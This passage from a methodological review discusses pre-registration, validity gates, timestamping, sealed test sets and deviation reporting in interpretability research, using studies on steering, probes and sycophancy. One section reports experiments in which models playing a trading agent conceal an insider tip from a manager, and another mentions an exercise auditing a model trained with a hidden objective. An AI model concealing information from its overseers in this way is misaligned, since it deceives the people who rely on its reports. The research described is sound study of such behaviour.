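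Before each measurement, Xun wrote a file with the thresholds, test worlds, seeds, statistics and permitted sentences. Xun then recorded the file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The plan was a tree of frozen branches, so each result determined what Xun could claim and which experiment could follow. All three gates in the first stage failed.

| Question | Threshold | Result |
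|---|---|---|
| Does removing the observations change the model's answer in enough worlds to measure? | 25 of 50 worlds | 11 of 50 |
| Do the model's features look alike for the two types of evidence? | Similarity of 0.7 | 0.061 to 0.068 |
| Does a probe for the signal work on kinds of world it hasn't seen? | Above a registered floor | 0.366 in the worst case, where 0.5 is guessing |

The second gate was badly calibrated, because even features from the same family of worlds had an average similarity of only 0.431. A positive control would have shown this. The verdict would probably have been the same with a better threshold, since 0.068 is also below the bottom of the reference range (0.144).

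Probes and similarity measures had not led to a usable signal, so Xun turned to interventions. In the 11 measurable worlds, copying activations at the tokens that held the observations restored about 80% of the lost change in behaviour, compared with 19–33% at other tokens, which suggested where to intervene. In the registered follow-up, Xun screened 608 worlds and found 48 that met the conditions for the test. The best site restored 89%, above the threshold of 50%. The method shows where the behaviour can be changed, but it isn't a practical way to change it because it needs activations from a run that already behaves as desired.

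Xun next built a practical version that added a direction to the activations when a probe detected a problematic world. This version failed three of its five registered criteria. For example, the model's answers should have averaged at most 0.08 in worlds with no causal effect, but they averaged 0.38. In the first log entry, Xun blamed the intervention for disturbing the model without helping it. But the detailed records showed that the detector had not fired once in 2,400 attempts on the worlds that needed it, so the intervention had never run. The third gate had already shown that such probes did badly on new kinds of world.

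Xun then registered an amendment that removed the detector and added the direction every time, at half and full strength. Xun registered it before collecting any data from the new experiment, but the experiment reused the same 50 test worlds. The reuse probably did little harm, because the failed test had only shown how the unaltered model behaved on those worlds. The average fell from 0.38 to 0.31 at half strength and 0.26 at full strength, still far above 0.08. The plan called for cancelling the follow-up in that case, and Xun cancelled it.

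It also triggered a sentence that claims too much: "the linear release family, fixed and adaptive alike, is bounded as a whole". Xun had tested only two strengths at one site, and the average was still falling at the higher one. The average may have fallen simply because the direction made all the answers smaller. The model's response to true causal effects shrank by almost the same proportion as the error, about 18% at half strength and 31% at full strength. Fixing a sentence in advance stops a researcher from adjusting it to the result, but the sentence can still claim more than the experiment tests.

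### Validity before support

In Xun's plan, the number of times the detector fired was a diagnostic with no threshold. If the plan had required that number to meet a threshold, the test of the practical version would have counted as invalid instead of appearing to show that the intervention didn't work.

Panossian (2026), in *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, used a stricter order. This behavioural study tested whether two GPT models write more similar programs from a theory when it is given as labelled instructions instead of prose. Panossian registered 13 validity checks for each of two stages and tested only valid runs against the 27 criteria for support. The validity checks came first because a corrupted run can produce numbers that look like a null result. This order also stops researchers from deciding whether a fault matters after they have seen the direction of the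 results.

The plan fixed the wording allowed for each outcome. If a valid run failed any criterion, Panossian had to write that the hypothesis "was not supported under the frozen SPECFORM conditions" (SPECFORM is the study's name) and then list every failed criterion. If a run was invalid, Panossian could state only what had gone wrong and that no conclusion followed.

Panossian didn't fully keep to these rules. In the second stage, a local check of some stored files timed out in three runs, and Panossian repeated them. The registered plan allowed only one attempt per run and classed such a failure as invalid. Panossian argued that the fault could not have affected the data and reported "not supported" instead. The argument is plausible, but the plan was meant to rule out this kind of judgement. The overall verdict doesn't depend on this judgement, since support required both stages to pass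 and the first had failed. A better plan would have limited the validity checks to faults that could distort the result and said how to handle a timeout.

*What Does a Harness Repair?* used a much harsher rule, under which any recorded deviation made every claim in the study "descriptive only". One deviation occurred, so the paper gives no verdicts for that study.

A plan should also cover the case where a comparison leaves no room for the predicted effect. Bronder expected Claude to accept about 10% of false claims in plain text and 29% in tool results. Claude accepted all 60 in plain text and 57 of 60 in tool results. The registered test could not succeed because the rate for tool results could not exceed 100%. Bronder reported that the criterion had failed and warned against treating the two formats as equivalent. A gate requiring a plain-text rate below, say, 80% would have marked the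 test as uninformative.

### Proving when the team froze the plan

Readers need some way to check that the plan came before the results. The common methods differ in how much they leave to trust.

| Method | What outsiders can check | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | The registry's own date for the exact text | A team can keep a plan private for years, or register several |
| Public commit (a saved version in an online code repository) | The text, and when it became public if the host recorded this | The date in the commit itself comes from the author's computer |
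| Private repository | Nothing without the author's help | The author can rewrite the history before showing it to anyone |
| Hash sent to a timestamping service | That this exact file existed by that date | The team can timestamp several plans and reveal one |
| Committed random seed | That the team didn't change the seed after committing to it | The team can try many seeds before committing to one |

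The Open Science Framework (OSF) runs the main registry, which lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, registered hashes of its files there at four points over about 55 hours. A private repository held the amendments made between those points. The paper states which of its dates have a public record and which depend on private records, so readers know how far to trust each date.

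*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* relied on public commits, and its plan described a null result as the more publishable outcome. This made it harder to present a null result later as a disappointment or a surprise.

Kaya kept the plan in a private repository and offers its history on request. Appendix A lists what Kaya registered on each of four days in November 2026, along with the changes and the registered analyses that the paper leaves out. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), a study of probes that act as safety monitors, gives the order of events for 88 registered predictions. The commit came before the recorded run for 83 predictions and after it for two. The other three have no recorded run time, but their training began about a minute after the commit, according to the clocks of two different machines. These details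 make the account more believable, but outsiders still have to trust the authors or ask for the logs.

Some papers overstate what such dates prove. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) calls the date of its commit an "immutable mark", but anyone can set a commit's date by hand. The paper also describes a program meant to block publication if the plan was missing or late, but admits that nobody ever switched it on. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) is more careful. It publishes hashes and file times for 16 plans, and acknowledges that the times come from a local computer and that depositing the files afterwards can't prove when someone wrote them.

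Xun mentions no outside timestamp either, and used the older MD5 hash. Cryptographers have known since the 2000s how to make two documents with the same MD5 hash, so a researcher could in principle prepare two plans and reveal the convenient one. Nothing suggests that Xun did this, but the newer SHA-256 would remove the doubt and is just as easy to use.

Bronder committed to random seeds that determined the details of two of his studies, and revealed them after the runs. In the first attempt at one study, a software fault produced a seed of all zeros. That attempt also lost its connection after three requests, so Bronder closed it and registered a new one. His paper lists 20 records of runs from the whole project, including pilots and failures. The list helps readers judge how much he tried, but the archive is private, so they can't check the list or the seeds.

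None of these methods requires anyone to read the plan before the test. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that people often leave it unclear whether preregistration includes peer review.

### Running the test before registering it

Even a perfect timestamp proves only that the plan existed by a certain date, and the team may have already run the test by then. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest researcher can "preregister" a finished study. This would be hard to hide in a clinical trial, because recruiting and treating patients takes months and involves many people. A researcher with an open model can run a test alone in minutes. Xun's last two experiments took about 13 and 9 minutes of computing time. In the compression study with the unused program, running two pilots and writing both verdicts took about 15 minutes.

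A team that privately runs its test prompts before registering its plan can also learn the exact result in advance, because many studies make the model choose the most likely next token every time, which removes randomness. When Kaya reran two of the models on 100 prompts, every reply was identical.

A team could keep testing with fresh prompts until it passed by luck. Suppose a direction has a true effect of exactly 10 points, so it should fail the test in the sample plan but will pass 5% of the time by chance. After 14 private attempts, the chance of at least one pass is $1-0.95^{14} \approx 51\%$, and at ten minutes each the attempts would take 2 hours and 20 minutes. An honest team can also see its results early by accident, for instance by debugging its code on the real test prompts.

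*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) raises the related problem that registration commits researchers to a plan but doesn't show that they carried it out. Researchers control their own logs and choose which runs to share. This is easier to check with open models, because others can run the frozen code on the same model and compare the results. However, they can't tell from this whether the team had seen results before freezing the plan.

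### Test data the team could not have seen

Private practice runs on data other than the test data do no harm, because they are exploration. The remedies therefore aim to prevent the team from accessing the test data until it has frozen the plan.

A researcher can seal the plan first and use a later random event to select the data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a signed random number every minute. Panossian sealed the plan 1 hour and 54 minutes before a chosen number appeared, then used that number to assign the formats, so nobody could have fitted the analysis to the assignment. Panossian had sealed and abandoned three earlier versions, without reading any results according to the paper, and acknowledges that experience with them could have influenced the final design. A later random number would offer much less protection if a researcher could discard versions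 without disclosing them.

The sample plan uses a random number in this way to draw 200 prompt families from a bank of 2,000. The team could still run the model on the whole bank beforehand, but it would gain less than from running it on the actual test requests. Suppose it privately compares 20 equally good settings with independent errors and registers the one with the largest measured effect. If it uses the actual 200 test requests, the standard error is about 3.06 points, and luck will exaggerate the winner's effect by about 5.7 points on average. If it uses one request from each of the 2,000 families, the standard error is about 0.97 points and the average exaggeration is about 1.8. The random draw doesn't help with any peculiarity that runs through the whole bank.

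A third party can remove the remaining 1.8 points by writing the test requests and keeping them secret. The team would hand over its frozen code, and the third party would run it once and publish the result whatever it was. Protein scientists have done something similar since 1994, in a regular competition to predict structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. For a test of refusal, the third party would need to write requests that fit the declared population and replace them after use. It would also have to be independent enough to publish a result that embarrassed the team.

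A team could instead register a test on a model that its developer hasn't released. Outsiders can't have run such a model, so a public plan dated before the release is strong evidence that they hadn't seen the results when they wrote it, though the developer's own staff could have. The plan would usually have to freeze a procedure, such as "use the layer 45% of the way through the model", instead of a layer number. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the original finding might still be correct for the old model. This remedy therefore suits claims about a family of models better than claims about a single model.

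The registered interpretability studies described here come mostly from single authors or small groups. They don't show whether the major AI laboratories or public institutes register their own interpretability tests, and a laboratory could also freeze its plans without making them public. Laboratories have used blinding, which offers some of the same protection because researchers can't adjust their methods to fit an answer they don't have. In 2025, Anthropic described an exercise in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams, free to explore however they liked, tried to discover it. Three succeeded, some with the help of sparse autoencoders.

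## Reading the verdict: failed tests, deviations and follow-up studies

After carrying out a frozen plan, a team still has to decide which of four outcomes it has reached. The result may support the claim or fail to support it. The test may be uninformative because a control or gate failed, so that the result could have been the same whether the claim was true or false. Or the run may be invalid because the team departed from the plan in a way that could have changed the result. The sample plan also used "invalid" for failed gates, but the two problems need different fixes.

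| Outcome | In the steering example | Permitted sentence | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | All gates pass, and the interval lies above 10 points | "Adding this direction raised this model's refusals of harmless requests by more than 10 points." | Test other prompts or models |
| Not supported | All gates pass, but the interval reaches 10 points or lower | "The test did not establish an effect of more than 10 points." | Explore why, and register any new idea as a new test |
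| Uninformative | The known refusal direction misses the threshold too | "This test could not have detected the effect, so we draw no conclusion." | Improve the method, then register a new test |
| Invalid | The code steered at layer 15 instead of layer 14 | "The run did not follow the plan, so it does not test the claim." | Repeat the run, on new requests if anyone has seen the results |

A failed test can be evidence against a claim or inconclusive. If the claim is that an effect exceeds 10 points, an interval from −1 to 9 rules that out, so the team can also report that the evidence counts against the claim. An interval from 5 to 15 leaves the question open, and the team probably needed more requests.

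As in Panossian's plan, the team should settle whether the run was valid and informative before it looks at the main result.

### A sealed test that failed

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model represents the option it is about to reject. Gemma-4-31B read the rules of an invented map, in which actions A and B led along separate branches to different rewards, and had to choose the better action. Sion recorded the activation at the last token before the answer and used a probe to identify the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. A pair of maps counted as a success only if the probe was right on both, which independent guesses would achieve in 1 of 36 pairs, or 2.8%.

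Two checks changed the study before the work on activations began. The first model, Qwen3-4B, chose correctly on only 9 of 16 simple maps, below the registered minimum of 70%, so Sion replaced it. An audit of 300 pilot maps then showed that the original target, the last state on the rejected branch, always had the lowest reward in the prompt. A probe could have identified the target from the smallest number alone, so Sion chose a different one.

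The plan required the probe to beat four baselines, with the 95% interval for each difference entirely above zero. One of these, the text baseline, used only seven features of the prompt's text and the model's answer, and no activations. Sion froze the probe and opened the sealed test set once. On 293 usable pairs, the probe was right 2.0% of the time and the text baseline 19.5% (difference −17.4 points, interval −22.0 to −12.9). The probe beat only one of the four baselines, so the hypothesis was not supported.

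This failure was predictable from the development data, on which the probe had scored 3.0% and the text baseline 15.6%. Sion went ahead because the plan was frozen. Nobody had analysed the sealed data yet, so a dated amendment would also have been legitimate, and it would have saved those data for a better probe.

Sion then looked for the cause in the development data. Simple linear probes could decode the model's choice from its activations with 97–100% accuracy. But the registered probe could not reliably identify even the first state on the *chosen* branch, which appears in the prompt next to the chosen action. The probe represented each candidate by the model's standard embedding of the label, taken out of context, which apparently wasn't enough to match labels with activations. The sealed test's result therefore reflects this probe's limits and is little evidence about the model. The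 test would have counted as uninformative if the plan had required the probe to find that first state as a positive control.

A better probe represented each candidate state by the model's activation at that state's label. It identified the rejected state on both maps in about 69% of development pairs, and Sion prepared a second sealed test. But only two states appear at the second step of each map, one on each branch, and a decoder that identified the chosen state and returned the other one scored 82%. So the probe could have passed the new test without using any information specific to the rejected branch, and adding more maps would not have fixed this. Sion cancelled the test before generating its data.

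### A chance level that depends on the guesser

In the redesigned task, the rejected branch forks into one continuation that leads to a reward and another that leads to a dead end. These outcomes are swapped between the two maps in a pair, while the chosen branch stays the same. In the main condition, the lines that differ come after the candidate labels in the prompt, so the activations at those labels are identical for both maps. A decoder that uses only those activations and the model's choice must therefore give the same answer for both maps, which will be correct for exactly one of them.

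Sion first planned to count the pairs in which the probe was right on both maps and compare the share with 25%, which is what two independent coin flips would give. To see why that is wrong, suppose a probe knows nothing about which continuation leads to the reward, and gives different answers on the two maps with probability $d$. When its answers match, one is right and one is wrong. When they differ, they are either both right or both wrong, with equal probability. So

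$$P(\text{both right}) = (1-d)\times 0 + d \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{d}{2}$$

For independent guesses, $d$ is one half, which gives 25%. A guesser that always answers the two maps differently has $d = 1$ and gets both right 50% of the time. A probe might behave like this if it reacted to an irrelevant difference between the prompts. In Sion's simulations, such a guesser passed the 25% test every time.

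The average accuracy per map doesn't depend on $d$:

$$(1-d)\times\tfrac{1}{2} + d\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Sion therefore switched to accuracy per map, with a chance level of 50%, and treated each family of related maps as one observation because the answers within a pair depend on each other. With these changes, useless probes passed 2.5% and 2.2% of the time for the two types of guesser, each tested on 5,000 simulated datasets, against an intended rate of 2.5%. Sion recorded this amendment before collecting any activations for the new design.

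In the first run of the redesigned task, accuracy on the rejected branch was 47.9%. But accuracy on the new positive control, in which the probe had to find the first state on the chosen branch among 12 candidates, was only 39.9%, below the 80% required by the plan. Sion classed the run as inconclusive and generated 3,000 more maps. This time Sion used the positive control to choose the layer, so that the result of interest could not influence the choice, and calculated the final figures on separate families. Accuracy on the control rose to 88.6%. The probe identified the right continuation 75.6% of the time on the chosen branch and 52.1% of the time on the rejected branch (interval 48.0% to 55.7%, p = 0.18).

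That last figure is exploratory because the registered criteria for this stage covered only whether the probe was sensitive enough, and Sion didn't run another sealed test. With 600 families, such a test would have had about 35% power if the true accuracy was near 52%. Sion also set no equivalence bounds, so the figure doesn't show that the model lacks the information. When the swapped lines came *before* the candidate labels, accuracy was 70.3%, so the near-chance result doesn't extend to every prompt order.

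### Failed checks in a study of deception

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports five experiments on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B that examine what researchers can infer from a deceptive-looking answer about the process that produced it. Shkolnikov mostly measured the probabilities each model gave to a truthful and a false answer, rather than relying on the answer it produced.

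| Experiment | Registered | Question | What the results permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | If a model says which number it secretly chose, had it chosen one earlier? | The later answer doesn't show this |
| 2 | Yes | Does a false answer show that the model preferred it? | No, since random sampling can select an answer the model ranks lower |
| 3 | Yes | Does concealment depend on what the listener knows, and on who profits? | Yes for the listener's knowledge. No conclusion about profit |
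| 4 | No | Does a goal lead to concealment as strongly as explicit instructions to conceal? | Not in these prompts, but this isn't confirmatory evidence |
| 5 | Yes | Does the model conceal more because its report could change the listener's beliefs? | No conclusion |

Experiments 3 and 5 depended on manipulation checks, questions that show whether the model has taken in what the prompt told it. In experiment 3, the model played a trading agent that had acted on an inside tip, and a manager asked whether it had received non-public information. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was higher by an average of 33 percentage points for Gemma and 13 for Qwen. The differences depended strongly on wording, at 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was framed positively, but only 8 and 1 when it was framed negatively. These figures come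 from prompts in which the answer had no financial consequences, whereas the pre-registered comparison also covered the other prompts.

In some prompts, concealment would protect the profits, and in others it would forfeit them. The checks on these prompts fell below the registered standard. Similar answers to both kinds of prompt could have meant either that profit didn't affect the models' answers or that the models had lost track of who would profit. Shkolnikov therefore reports the difference between the two kinds of prompt but draws no conclusion from it. An earlier rule had kept the difference out of the results if a check failed. Publishing it is better because it shows readers that nobody used the check to hide an awkward result.

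The failure also affected a second comparison that used the same prompts. Telling the agent to maximise returns increased concealment even when concealment would cost it the profits. The result is interesting because an agent pursuing that goal should have concealed less, but Shkolnikov labels it exploratory.

Experiment 5 followed up on why the manager's knowledge mattered. Its first run failed the manipulation checks, so Shkolnikov reported it as failed and revised the prompts. In the second run, the models didn't reliably distinguish a manager with partial records from the other cases. Shkolnikov therefore doesn't claim that concealment falls step by step as the manager knows more, or that the manager's beliefs explain the effect in experiment 3.

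The largest effect came from the unregistered experiment. Spelling out a strategy of concealment raised the preference for that strategy by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with stating only a goal and circumstances that gave a reason to conceal. Shkolnikov fixed the design beforehand but settled the analysis rules after data collection began, and says readers shouldn't treat the result as confirmatory. Shkolnikov also doesn't claim that any deceptive goal belonged to the models themselves, since the prompts or the training data could have supplied it.

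### When no registered hypothesis survives

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied what happens to a model's confidence when a user disputes its answer. Before generating any data, Tran registered two hypotheses about users who push a wrong answer:

- A probe trained on the activations of the model's first answer, and then frozen, would predict whether the second answer was correct better than the model's stated confidence would.
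- The model's stated confidence would rise under pressure, while the probe's estimate would not.

Stated confidence fell by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the second hypothesis was wrong. The probe's advantage was 0.06, with an interval that included zero, so the first hypothesis was unsupported but still possible. The plan specified that the work would continue if neither hypothesis was supported. Tran reports both failures and labels the rest of the paper exploratory, apart from two later registered studies.

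One exploratory result shows why that label matters. When a model kept a wrong answer after the user asked again, the probe's estimate of how likely the answer was to be correct tended to rise. This happened in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but the probe had been trained on the same questions. When Tran retrained it and tested it on held-out questions, the pattern held for two of six models.

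Another exploratory result concerned 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B had kept when the question was repeated once. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. Tran then registered a threshold for new runs. If any message that didn't contain an answer corrected 15% or more of such errors, the claim that these errors resist correction would fail for that model.

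Every observed rate was below 15% under the registered method of marking answers but, as Tran points out, this does not show that the true rates are below 15%. For one kind of message, the largest model corrected 6 of 61 errors (9.8%), and the interval extended to 19.8%. The registered rule used only the estimate, so a small sample could pass it easily. Tran later collected larger samples for two models, which ruled out a true rate of 15% for most kinds of message but not for this one.

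The outcome also depended on the marking method. When language models marked the answers, the rate for this kind of message in Llama-3-8B was 24 of 160, exactly the 15% that would have overturned the claim. By the same marking, nine of those 24 answers were already correct before the message. The plan had named one method as primary, so Tran could report this result without having to choose between the two verdicts.

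### Why the same data cannot confirm the next idea

A failed test often suggests a better hypothesis, and the team may look for one in the results. Suppose the hypothetical steering test fails with an estimate of 6 points. The team sorts its 200 requests into five topics of 40 each and finds the direction raised refusals of medical requests by 13 points. It suspects the direction concerns medical advice.

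With 40 requests, the standard error is about 6 points. The largest of five independent estimates is on average 1.16 standard errors above the true value, or about 7 points here. So if the direction raises refusals by 6 points on every topic, the topic with the largest increase will show about 13 on average. The team should therefore expect a result like this even if medical requests are no different from the others. Its idea might still be right, but it needs new medical requests to test it, because it singled out the topic based on those 40 results.

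Sion ruled out reusing the test set, even to choose new methods. This is stricter than necessary if the next test uses fresh data.

A follow-up paper should also list the registered tests that came before it, because each new test is another chance to pass by luck.

### When an amendment is legitimate

A team may amend its plan if it records the change before anyone sees the affected data. The reason for the change should also hold whatever those data turn out to be. Sion's new chance level meets both conditions, since it came from algebra and simulations.

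Amendments after a failed gate need more care, because by then the team has usually seen some outcomes and might keep revising its prompts until the checks pass and the main result also looks good. Sion reduced this risk by choosing the new layer from the positive control alone and then testing on fresh families. A team could go further and keep the main outcome hidden until the gates pass.

Some changes are predictable enough to allow for in the plan. The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* examines how automated searches for better prompts depend on the data they use. Its plan permitted one change of graphics card before the first replication run. When the rented machine had no card free, the researchers moved to another machine and didn't have to count this as a deviation.

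### How to report a deviation

Shkolnikov's appendix lists each material problem, what was done about it, and how it affects the interpretation. It would be more useful if it also recorded when the researcher noticed each problem and whether they had seen the results by then, because a correction made without knowing the results deserves more trust than the same correction made afterwards.

Where possible, the team should also give the result with and without the deviation, as Fafuła did with the late word list. If it can't recover the planned result, it can often calculate the worst case. Suppose the steering test gives an estimate of 18 points with a lower limit of 13.0, and the team then finds that 2 of the 200 requests ran with the wrong chat template. At worst, both counted as switches from answering to refusing when the correct template would have produced the opposite switch. The estimate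 would then be 16 points and the lower limit about 10.9, still above the threshold of 10. With four such requests, the lower limit could fall to 8.8, and the team could no longer claim support.

The right response to a failed gate may also depend on a fault in the gate itself, such as Xun's badly calibrated similarity threshold. The team should still record the gate as failed and explain the fault separately.

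### The cost of a strict rule

The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* had a rule that any recorded deviation makes every claim descriptive, so it lost all its verdicts to one trivial error. The plan called for the researchers to hash all the requests they would send to the models and commit the hashes before the first replication run. Instead, their code saved each set of requests and its hash on the machine that ran the study, just before sending the requests.

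The researchers disclosed the change in a dated addendum before those runs, but didn't class it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, concluded in a review that the change was a deviation under their own rule. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the analysis no longer gave a verdict on any of the twelve claims, including the five that had met their criteria.

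One of the affected results concerned searches on data in which 80% of the examples had the same label. In one comparison, the model recognised 57.6% of the rarer cases with prompts from these searches, and 74.9% with prompts from searches on evenly divided data. The missing hashes can't have caused that difference, but without them it is harder for outsiders to check that nobody altered the requests after the runs began. Readers still have the estimates and intervals, but none of the claims counts as confirmed.

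The researchers acknowledge that they adopted the strict reading after they knew the results. Choosing a rule that late is normally a warning sign, but this one removed favourable verdicts, so it's hard to see how it could have benefited them. Another team might record fewer deviations under such a rule, because it would lose the whole study over a single entry in the log.

A lenient rule has the opposite weakness, because researchers can nearly always argue that a departure was harmless, and they will find the argument more convincing when they like the result. Panossian's exception for the timeouts relied on such an argument.

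A plan can avoid both problems by sorting deviations in advance by what they could have affected. A fault that could have changed the data, such as steering at the wrong layer, would make the run invalid. A change to the analysis would make the affected claim exploratory unless the planned analysis gave the same verdict. A lapse in record-keeping would leave the verdicts unchanged, but the report would note what outsiders can no longer check. Someone who hasn't seen the results should decide which category applies. Under this rule, the missing hashes would have been noted, and the verdicts on the five claims would have stood.

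## Does pre-registration help? Evidence and objections

Gates, sealed test sets and logs of deviations take time, so it matters whether they make published results more reliable. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, psychology and economics, and nearly all of it compares studies that differ in other ways besides registration.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

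Researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publication, and none of the earlier ones. Registration required them to name their primary outcome in advance. Twelve of the later trials showed a significant benefit on another cardiovascular outcome. Without the requirement, the researchers might have presented that benefit as the main result, and the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

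Registration began exactly at the dividing date, so this comparison can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care had improved, which left less room for new treatments to help, and the NHLBI had become more involved in designing trials. The outcomes measured also changed, but this doesn't seem to explain the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure or artery narrowing, which are easier to shift than the death rate. But among trials that measured deaths or events such as strokes, 7 of the 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones, by a rough count from the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list.

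### Registered reports and ordinary registration

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

The figure of 96% is too high to be a fair record of what psychologists find, since even if every hypothesis had been true, the tests would have needed an average power of 96% to produce it. But the gap doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from fixing the plan in advance, because registered reports differ in other ways. Journals publish them whatever the results, including negative ones, and researchers may choose the format for claims they already doubt, for instance when repeating someone else's experiment.

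The evidence for ordinary pre-registration is weaker. Psychologists matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 unregistered ones on similar topics and left out registered reports. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included a power calculation, but they didn't have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. In two earlier comparisons, preregistered studies did have a lower share of positive results (64% against 79%, and 48% against 66%), but both comparisons included registered reports.

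Pre-registration may do little when the plan is vague. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) checked 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in leading economics journals for signs of publication bias and p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result). Registration alone made no clear difference, but studies that had also specified their analyses in advance showed less of both. Researchers who write detailed plans may be more careful anyway, but the result suggests that a team gains little by registering "this direction controls refusal" without specifying the layer, the metric and the threshold.

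### Plans that researchers did not follow

A detailed plan also helps only if researchers follow it or say where they didn't. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 studies that had earned a preregistration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two had no deviations from their plans, and one disclosed all of its deviations. The other 24 (89%) didn't fully disclose at least one deviation, most often in the statistical analysis (13 studies) or the rules for excluding data (12). Claesen and colleagues couldn't assess another 11 plans, either because they couldn't tell which document was final or because the plan lacked basic details.

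They didn't measure whether the deviations changed any conclusions, and some deviations were trivial. But they also gave vague plans the benefit of the doubt, which makes deviations look rarer than they were. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* similarly found that only four papers, 28% of its sample, followed their plans or disclosed every change.

Researchers may not disclose departures from their plans because they expect readers to hold it against them. In *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of those who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible. Of those who had preregistered, 17% said they had encountered this problem. Having the plan reviewed seems to help. Clayson and colleagues (2025) found that 92% of registered reports on brain recordings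 followed the plan or disclosed every change, compared with 60% of studies whose plans nobody had reviewed.

In 2023, a prominent paper by Protzko and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour* reported that four laboratories had replicated one another's new findings with great success. It credited practices such as large samples and pre-registration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. Its editors said the authors had not pre-registered the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although the paper stated that they had, and had chosen some of them with knowledge of the data. The authors accepted that their statements about pre-registration were wrong but disputed the editors' other concerns.

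The individual experiments had registered plans, but no registered plan covered the claim about all of them together. An interpretability team could make the same mistake by registering a test on each of six models and deciding afterwards how to combine the results.

### The lack of controlled evidence in interpretability

There seems to be no controlled evidence on whether pre-registration helps interpretability research. Nobody appears to have assigned teams at random to register or not, or to have matched registered studies with similar unregistered ones and compared how well their findings held up. The registered studies report many failures, including 13 of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses and Tran's first two. But researchers who choose to register may be unusually willing to publish failures anyway.

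To test whether pre-registration helps, researchers could check claims from registered and unregistered studies on new prompts. If 50% of the unregistered claims and 70% of the registered ones held up, they would need about 90 claims of each kind to detect the difference with 80% power. The field probably doesn't have 90 comparable registered claims yet.

### Whether open data make the plan unnecessary

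Some critics think registration would add nothing even if everyone did it properly. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A registered plan provides historical transparency, which lets readers compare what the researchers did with what they had planned. Contemporary transparency lets readers compare it with what the researchers could have done instead. This requires researchers to explain their choices, publish their data and code, and show whether other reasonable analyses give the same result. Rubin argues that readers who have all this don't need to know which analysis came first.

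He also argues that the line between exploratory and confirmatory research is unclear. Suppose a team finds that steering at layer 14 raises refusals and then discovers that another group predicted this two years earlier. The test looks exploratory because the team thought of the hypothesis after seeing the data. But it also looks confirmatory because the other group made the prediction before the data existed. Defining "confirmatory" as "preregistered" would remove the ambiguity, but then it would be circular to claim that registration makes results more credible by marking them as confirmatory.

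Old predictions don't solve the problem of selection, however. If other papers had predicted layers 10, 12 and 17, the team could have cited one of them to support a result at any of those layers too. The team would need to show that it would have cited the same prediction whatever the data looked like.

Open data also help less in interpretability than in Rubin's example, in which researchers test 20 colours of jelly bean and use the result for one colour to claim that jelly beans cause acne. Anyone who opens the full data will see the other 19 colours, although Rubin acknowledges that researchers could delete them. Interpretability teams often don't save the prompt sets and steering strengths they try and abandon, so these can be missing from open data even when nobody has deleted anything.

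Checking a result against other analyses is less reliable when they all use the same prompts, because one lucky sample can inflate many results at once, as it did with the correlated layers. Testing on new prompts would show whether the results were due to luck, provided the team had chosen its analyses in advance.

Rubin is right that registering a test in advance doesn't make it well designed. He points out that a well-justified threshold is more convincing than a poorly justified one, even if only the latter was registered. Fafuła's registered confidence cutoff of 0.45 illustrates his point.

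### Whether weak theory is the real fault

Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argue that registration addresses the wrong problem. Many hypotheses in psychology follow so loosely from their theories that neither a failed nor a successful prediction is much evidence about the theory. Interpretability has the same difficulty. Any of Joad and colleagues' 11 directions would probably have passed a registered steering test, but passing wouldn't have shown what the direction represents.

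*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer et al., 2021) adds a statistical argument. A plan can contain a mistake, and researchers who follow it strictly will then draw an invalid conclusion. Departing from the plan can make the analysis better or worse. The validity of a result depends on whether the calculation accounts for how the researchers chose the analysis, which the paper illustrates with simulations of a million tests. The corrected p-value for cancer cutoffs accounts for this choice, so it is valid even though the researchers picked the cutoff after seeing who relapsed.

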